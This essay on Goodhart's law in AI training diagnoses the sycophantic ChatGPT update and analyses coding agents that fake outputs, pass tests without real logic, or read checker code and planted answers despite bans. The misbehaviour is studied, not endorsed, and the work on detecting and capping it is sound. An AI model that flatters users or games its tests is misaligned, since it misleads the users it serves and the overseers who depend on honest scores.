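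The size of an A/B test matters for the same reason. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 10,000 users would include about seven of them. Their reactions could not move the average, and some of them might rate the most harmful answers highly.

### Which mechanism?

Pure noise is the easiest diagnosis to reject. OpenAI chose HH from several versions, so luck probably exaggerated its lead in the A/B test. But random error in the ratings would not push a model's behavior consistently toward flattery. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Those included the late-March version that OpenAI restored, so two updates in a row leaned the same way. Comparing HH only with its predecessor would therefore have understated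 its sycophancy.

Causal divergence fits the public evidence best. Users tend to like good answers, but they also like agreement, so a model can earn approval by agreeing more without being more helpful. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined the update found it had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

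Extremal divergence could also have contributed. A little warmth may help people, but the amount that HH produced repelled many of them. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Flattery that pleases someone on the first day may annoy them after a week, and a short trial would end before then.

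*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) offers a way to separate the two. It compares the rewards of answers that agree with a user's false belief with those of answers that correct it. In the paper's idealized version of training, each update multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimization. When β is small, agreement increases if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When β is large, the change in agreement depends mostly on the highest rewards in each group.

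Suppose the rewards are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for agreeing answers, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 for correcting ones. The average of e^(βr) is then e^(1.125β²) for agreement and e^(0.5β + 0.5β²) for correction. Agreement is less common than before optimization when β is below 0.8, and more common when β is above it. A company that saw sycophancy grow from the start of training would suspect a causal fault in the reward. If sycophancy appeared only under strong optimization, the company would suspect extremal divergence, or noisier scores for agreeing answers, which can have the same effect in best-of-N.

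Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions and tested how open reward models scored the answers. On about 30 to 40 percent of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The fault can therefore exist among ordinary answers, before any strong optimization. OpenAI has not published the same measurement for its own reward signals.

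No published evidence establishes adversarial divergence, because training that rewards agreement would make a model agreeable even if it had no aim of its own. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model treated vulnerable users differently, but training had rewarded it for doing so, and its written reasoning almost always appealed to the user's well-being.

People at OpenAI had a competing interest because daily and weekly return rates had become important measures of success. Choosing the version that users return to doesn't show an intent to exploit the measure, but it makes the goal less clear. If OpenAI wanted growth as well as good advice, HH achieved part of what the company wanted.

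### Records and experiments that would decide

OpenAI probably has most of the evidence needed for a firmer diagnosis:

- Saved versions from different points in training would show whether sycophancy grew steadily or appeared suddenly.
- Training the model again without the thumbs-up signal, and then without each of the other changes, would show which of them mattered and whether they had to act together.
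- The A/B results for every version, with the number of users, would show how much of HH's lead could be luck.
- Ratings from the days after launch would show whether typical users turned against the update. The people who complained online were not a random sample. If average ratings stayed high, approval itself was the wrong measure. If they fell, the trial had been too short or too small.

In a new experiment, researchers could vary the flattery directly by rewriting answers with no compliments, one compliment or several, while keeping the advice fixed. They would then collect user ratings and expert judgments of each version. As with answer length, the amount of flattery at which a gap opened between the two would help to separate causal from extremal divergence. To test for an adversary, they could train copies of the model to hold different beliefs about what its graders reward, as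 researchers did with o3.

### The checks that OpenAI added

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It had already said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

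Only some of these changes address the shared error. A sycophancy test can use questions with known answers, so its score doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the reply. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which someone has to check the citations to tell whether an answer is sourced or only looks sourced. Volunteers, though, may like flattery as much as other users do. Tracking long-term satisfaction would expose flattery only when users tire of it rather than keep coming back for it.

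Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief, just large enough to keep training from making those answers more common. In the example above, with β = 2, the penalty would be 0.75. They have proved that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they have not tested it. The method also needs a detector for agreement with false beliefs, and they warn that a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

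Later events suggest that user approval remained a poor guide. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, after reports of psychotic episodes among users, so many people objected that it restored the model for paying subscribers. It finally retired GPT-4o in February 2026, officially because of declining traffic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI officials had also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

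## What the tests can and cannot tell apart

A causal fault best explains the sycophantic ChatGPT update, but the public evidence doesn't exclude extremal divergence. Most of the other cases are also partly unresolved. The table lists the main results and what each implies about the four mechanisms. "Rules out" means a mechanism can't be the main explanation for that result, and "open" means it may or may not be at work.

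| Result | Noise | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gold score rises and then falls as optimization increases (reward model and gold model) | Rules out only normal noise of equal size at every level of quality | Open | Open | Open | Gold labels at several strengths of optimization |
| The highest-scoring answers are worse than those just below them (best-of-N audit) | As above | Open | Open | Open | Gold labels near the top of the score range |
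| The same images or models get different ratings the second time (ImageNet, Chatbot Arena) | Supports | Open | Open | Open | A second measurement with independent errors |
| Lengthening an answer changes its score but not its quality (length bias) | Rules out | Open | Supports | Open | Control of the inputs, gold labels |
| Outputs move away from familiar ones (drift alarms) | Open | Open | Open | Open | Outputs from before and after optimization |
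| Classrooms with odd answer patterns lose far more on a secure retest than others with large gains (Chicago) | Rules out | Rules out | Supports | Supports | Comparable agents, records of individual answers |
| An agent passes tests that contradict its task (coding agents) | Rules out | Open | Supports | Open | Control of the tests |
| An agent opens planted solutions despite a clear ban (coding agents) | Rules out | Open | Supports | Open | Planted files, access logs |
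| An agent's choices follow its beliefs about the grader (coding agents) | Rules out | Open | Open | Supports | Copies of the model trained to hold different beliefs |
| User ratings and return visits rise as a chatbot becomes more flattering (ChatGPT) | Rules out | Open | Supports | Open | Labels that don't depend on users' approval |

Each of these results is consistent with more than one mechanism. Even the Chicago retest fits both the adversarial and causal mechanisms, because teachers who change answer sheets are adversaries using a causal route. Gold labels can show that a score has failed, but on their own they reveal little about why. Experiments that changed something, such as an answer's length, the tests or a model's beliefs, gave more specific but narrower results, as did comparisons between similar agents. For example, the software that Roth and colleagues used detects only the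 shortcuts they planted.

### Two faults with the same curve

A small example shows why gold labels give so little information about the cause. Two companies score answers with M = G + X, where G is an answer's quality and X is an error. G and X are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. At one company, the scorer draws a new X every time it runs, as a language model judge might if it samples its verdicts. At the other, X is the answer's length, in standard deviations from the average, so the scorer rewards length even though length has no effect on quality.

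At both companies, an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. Scores and qualities have the same joint distribution, so everything that depends only on them is the same too, including the best-of-N curve, the correlation and the gap between proxy and gold scores. More gold labels would make the curves more precise without separating the two cases. Two simple tests do separate them:

| | Redrawn error | Length preference |
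|---|---|---|
| Average second score of answers that first scored 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Average change in score when answers become one standard deviation longer | 0 | +1 |

Rescoring reveals the redrawn error, and lengthening the answers reveals the length preference. A hundred answers are enough for the lengthening test because the average change has a standard error of only 0.14, even with the redrawn error.

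An unchanged score on rescoring does not prove that the reward model favors length, because the error could instead come from that model's random seed. In that case, the same model would give 3 again, lengthening the answer would not change the score, and only adding a model trained with another seed would bring the average down to 1.5.

The shape of the curve doesn't identify the mechanism either. For best-of-N, it depends only on how average quality varies with score rank, and different faults can produce the same pattern.

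The correct label can also depend on the optimizer. Under selection alone, a reward model's preference for length acts like extra noise, and it becomes causal only when training teaches the model to write longer answers. A company that switches from best-of-N to reinforcement learning may have to change its diagnosis even if its reward model stays the same.

### Labels that move

People who know the categories well still disagree about how to apply them. One forum author tried to classify the habit of judging people's reasoning by how often they come to agree with you. Powerful people hear more agreement, so gaining power raises the measure without improving anyone's reasoning. The author called this adversarial, then causal, then noise, and finally adversarial again, and asked whether anyone wanted to argue for extremal.

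The example is hard to classify because the label depends on other people's motives. Subordinates who flatter their boss to get ahead are adversaries and those who defer out of habit are not, but the boss hears the same agreement from both. The author also found that noise and extremal divergence could look like the same error in different amounts. A manager's power slightly inflates agreement, while a dictator's power explains nearly all of it.

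The label sometimes depends on who counts as the measurer. Manheim and Garrabrant use a teacher who changes grades as an example of causal divergence, but they note in a footnote that this assumes the teacher regulates the system. If the teacher is an agent under someone else's rules, as in Chicago, the case is adversarial.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy defines the adversarial category in terms of agents but the others in terms of statistics, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover everything. They do overlap, since adversarial divergence always works through one of the others. The author later accepted the mixed definitions as probably the best anyone can do. The post also objects that ordinary noise isn't an example of Goodhart's law. If taller people are better at basketball on average, choosing by height won't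 find the best player, but height is as good a measure among very tall people as it was before selection.

Researchers also use "regressional", the term for noise-driven divergence, loosely. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) considers models that promise to read files one at a time and then read them in a batch. Nine raters could not reliably tell from the models' text how a model had read the files. The paper calls this regressional because the correlation between reward and usefulness breaks down at the optimum, but that description fits nearly every kind of Goodhart failure. "Causal" seems a better label, since the promise wins approval without affecting how the model reads the files, and adding raters who see only the text would not help detect the batch reading.

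Overfitting is another example. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), the forum post in which Garrabrant introduced the four categories, classifies many cases of overfitting as extremal. But it lists the usual protection against overfitting, holding back test data, among the remedies for noise.

In a forum post for the organization Convergence Analysis, Mateusz describes a proposal to replace all four categories with mistakes about a causal diagram, a chart of which variables affect which. Someone can be wrong about the arrows (structure), about how strongly or in what way one variable affects another (function), or about the random influences (randomness). Each mistake can arise because the person learned the wrong diagram, because the world changed afterward, or because the person's own intervention made the diagram wrong. Causal divergence becomes a mistake about structure, and extremal divergence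 becomes a mistake about function. Adversarial divergence becomes a case where the world differs from the one the person learned about.

This treats all the categories the same way, but it doesn't settle which label fits a given case. In Mateusz's version, regressional divergence occurs when an intervention affects the measure directly as well as through the goal. A purely random influence doesn't count, because the intervention can't affect it. By this rule, the length preference in the two-company example is regressional and the redrawn error is not, nearly the reverse of how most people would label them. The new adversarial category also omits the dependence of an agent's behavior on what it knows about the measure, which is what makes the agent detectable.

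### Four labels for eleven exploits

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) sorted 3,632 runs in which agents had exploited command-line tasks into 11 types of exploit. A run could be assigned several types, and the counts add up to 6,447, or about 1.8 per run. In June 2026, Belenky and colleagues wrote that these types map onto the four Goodhart mechanisms, and named a mechanism for four of the types. The last column of the table gives another mechanism that seems at least as defensible.

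| Type of exploit | Runs | Label from Belenky and colleagues | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests but contains no real logic | 2,243 | Extremal | Causal: the program passes by a route that does no useful work |
| Fabricates the expected output | 1,071 | Extremal | Causal, for the same reason |
| Follows the letter of the task but not its intent | 849 | Causal | Extremal: letter and intent agree for ordinary solutions |
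| Reads the checker's code or the answers | 529 | Adversarial | Causal: copying an answer doesn't solve the problem |

Belenky and colleagues define extremal divergence as the point past which more optimization makes the true result worse. A single run with fabricated output doesn't show such a point. To find one, an experimenter would have to vary how hard the agents try to pass the tests and check whether moderate effort produces working programs. "Extremal" is still defensible in a broader sense, because honestly written programs usually pass tests by working, and a program that fabricates its output falls outside that group.

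The adversarial label is the hardest to justify. Belenky and colleagues apply it when an optimizer actively exploits the gap between the measure and the goal. All of these agents had been prompted to look for ways to pass without solving the task, so this definition covers the fabricated outputs as much as the copied answers. Under the stricter definition, which requires an agent with a conflicting aim, none of the runs clearly qualifies, because the agents were following instructions. A run could also be both adversarial and extremal, if the agent reads the checker to find the expected output and then prints it.

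None of the four labels describes noise, although one of the remaining types might. In 339 runs, the agent used a trivial method that happened to pass. If it passed because the few test inputs were unusually easy, it would fail on new inputs of the same kind.

Belenky and colleagues suggest labeling every run with its mechanism and with the checker defect that made the exploit possible. The defect is probably more useful, since reviewers can often point to it in the code and it leads directly to a repair. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* classifies exploits by where they occur, such as in surface features of an answer, a judge's blind spots, or the tests and tools around a task. Reviewers can often see the location in a log, but they have to infer the mechanism. Before relying on mechanism labels, a company could have two people independently label the same 100 runs and check how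 often they agree.

### Whether a company needs the label

Belenky and colleagues think the taxonomy is important because each mechanism requires a different remedy. The two-company example shows how much this can matter. The table gives the average quality of the best of 100 answers, assuming that length varies equally at both companies and is unrelated to quality.

| | Redrawn error | Length preference |
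|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Average four scorings of each answer | 2.24 | 1.77 |
| Subtract one point per standard deviation of length | 1.45 | 2.51 |

Averaging does not reduce the length preference, and the length correction makes results worse at the company that had no length bias. A cap on N would not help either company, because expected quality keeps rising with N.

A cap can help if quality eventually falls, and choosing one doesn't require knowing the cause. Khalaf and colleagues tested their method for finding the best N on two kinds of fault. In one experiment, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and set each proxy score equal to the true quality, except at the top of the range, where higher scores meant lower quality. When this reversal affected the top 5 percent, a tuned version of best-of-N that picks partly at random gave about 10 percent more quality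 than the ordinary version, starting at around N = 50. In the other, they trained small reward models on a gold model's preferences, adding noise to a quarter of the labels in some runs. Wherever quality peaked, the same method found a good setting.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that needs only an upper limit on how much the proxy and the true reward differ. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Each reward corresponds to a direction in which these frequencies can change, and the angle between the two directions measures how much the rewards differ. Training first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. Once the policy reaches the edge of the achievable frequencies, it can only move along that edge, which may lower the true reward.

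Suppose the angle between the two rewards is at most 30 degrees. If the policy moves along an edge at 50 degrees to the proxy's direction, its angle to the true reward is at most 80 degrees, so the true reward still rises. If the edge is at 70 degrees, the angle could be 100 degrees, and the true reward could fall. Training should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below half its maximum (sin 30° = 0.5).

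The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments, which used small simulated environments. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against a fall in every possible true reward within the angle limit. If the real angle is larger than the limit, the rule may give no protection.

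*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* and the work on capping N show that a company can limit the damage without a diagnosis. Neither method improves the proxy, so the best possible result is the peak the faulty proxy allows. A sensible company would set a cap first, then look for the cause if that peak isn't good enough.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) leaves out the optimizer's motives and treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator, not of the agents. That makes sense as long as the agents can't affect how well the evaluator works. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) separates agents that shift their effort toward whatever a fixed evaluator measures from agents that produce work that is harder to evaluate. Better evaluation helps against the first kind. The paper offers only conjectures about the second, but they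 matter here because a cap relies on gold labels. If experts also find an agent's work harder to judge, the company may set the cap in the wrong place.

### An order of testing

A company diagnosing its optimizer should start with the cheapest tests whose results could change what it does. It first needs a gold measure that doesn't depend on the features the proxy rewards. In their legal experiment, Sahoo and Shenk tracked a separate score meant to reveal reliance on surface features, but it depended mostly on length, which training was already pushing to the limit. Before training, the score varied between 0.44 and 0.99. Afterward, nearly every answer scored about 0.99, and almost all were wrong. They conclude that a diagnostic has to be structurally independent of the proxy it monitors.

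Suppose the answers a company selects have an average proxy score of 3.0, but experts rate them 1.0 on average, using a scale that matches the proxy on ordinary answers. The company has to explain the gap of 2.0.

**Remeasurement.** The company scores the same answers with several other reward models, each trained on different raters' comparisons. It also scores some randomly chosen answers to check that the new models aren't just stricter. If the selected answers now average 2.2, errors specific to the original reward model account for 0.8 of the gap. The company can then average several models and lower its expectations for the answers it selects. It can't conclude that the remaining 1.2 is free of noise, because the models may share errors.

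Fresh data doesn't remove this problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where the data are randomized, the model is accurate and a separate sample is used for checking, yet none of the chosen treatment's predicted benefit is real. The model has the wrong form where data are sparse, like the earlier reward models that had seen only short answers.

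**Labels at the extremes.** Next, experts grade answers from the middle and top of the score range, plus some that a drift alarm flagged. The gap between score and grade can grow with the score even when nothing unusual happens at the top. In the two-company example, it grows from 0.5 at a score of 1 to 1.5 at a score of 3. A sudden bend is more informative, though it could come from unfamiliar answers or from noisier scores for bad ones. If quality falls beyond some point, the company can set a cap there immediately. If quality keeps rising, the company has no reason to select less hard within the range it tested and should work on the scorer instead.

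**Interventions.** The graded answers should help the company choose what to change. Suppose the experts complain about padding. The company shortens the selected answers without removing content, and the average score from the reward models drops from 2.2 to 1.5 while the experts' grade stays at 1.0. Padding then explains 0.7 points of the 1.2-point gap, which justifies correcting how the reward models treat length. A short optimization run should follow, to check that no other shortcut has replaced padding. If shortening had changed nothing, the company could have ruled out padding, but only for the lengths it tested.

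The company should report the remaining 0.5 as unexplained instead of assigning it to whichever mechanism it hasn't tested. The sizes of the parts are approximate because they can depend on the order of the tests. If long answers get noisier scores, for example, testing length before noise would divide the gap differently than testing noise first.

If the optimizer revises a prompt instead of a model's weights, the company can look for possible causes of a higher score in the text of the revision. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a revision that raised a judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Changing only the vocabulary in a set of explanations would test whether the words alone produced the gain.

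**Behavioral audit.** If the optimizer is an agent that can open files or edit tests, the company should read the agent's logs first, because a copied solution passes every remeasurement and so would pass the earlier tests. If an audit finds an exploit, the company should discard the score and repair the checker, whatever the agent's motive. If the behavior continues after an explicit ban, the company should restrict what the agent can access. Only an experiment that changes the agent's beliefs about the grader can justify treating the agent as responsive to selection, and even that wouldn't show that its aims conflict with the company's.

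An audit that finds no exploit is weaker evidence than one that finds an exploit, and how much weaker depends on the agent. When Bercovich and colleagues removed the agents' comments from the records, the same judge separated exploits from honest runs with an AUC of 0.95 for GPT-5.4 but 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company should therefore measure its detector's accuracy on known exploits by the agent it uses.

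The company can stop testing when none of the remaining explanations would change its next step. If padding and a misleading choice of words would both lead it to retrain the reward model on the same new comparisons, it doesn't need to know which one caused the problem. Another experiment is probably worth running if the company would add scorers under one explanation but take away an agent's access to the tests under another.
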